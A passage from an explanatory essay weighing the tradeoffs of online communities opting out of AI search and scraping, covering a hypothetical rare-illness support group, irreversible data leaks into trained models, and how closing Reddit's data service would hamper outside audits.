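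Opting out of AI search can also backfire. Suppose a support group for people with a rare illness withdraws its posts from Reddit Answers. Strangers would no longer see members' stories there out of context, but answers to questions about the illness would then draw on general health forums, where few people have it. The group would gain control over its words but lose influence over how others see its members. That might suit a group whose members fear exposure, but it might not suit one that wants to correct myths about the illness.

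Some choices are also easier to undo than others. r/museum later relaxed its AI ban, and a Stack Exchange site can leave a trial, but nobody can withdraw a leaked ID or reliably remove a comment from a model already trained on it.

Restricting scraping helps protect privacy but hinders oversight, because closing Reddit's public data service will make audits like Goyal and colleagues' much harder. Reddit could keep access open for approved researchers and moderators' bots while refusing AI companies, but it would then decide who can audit it.
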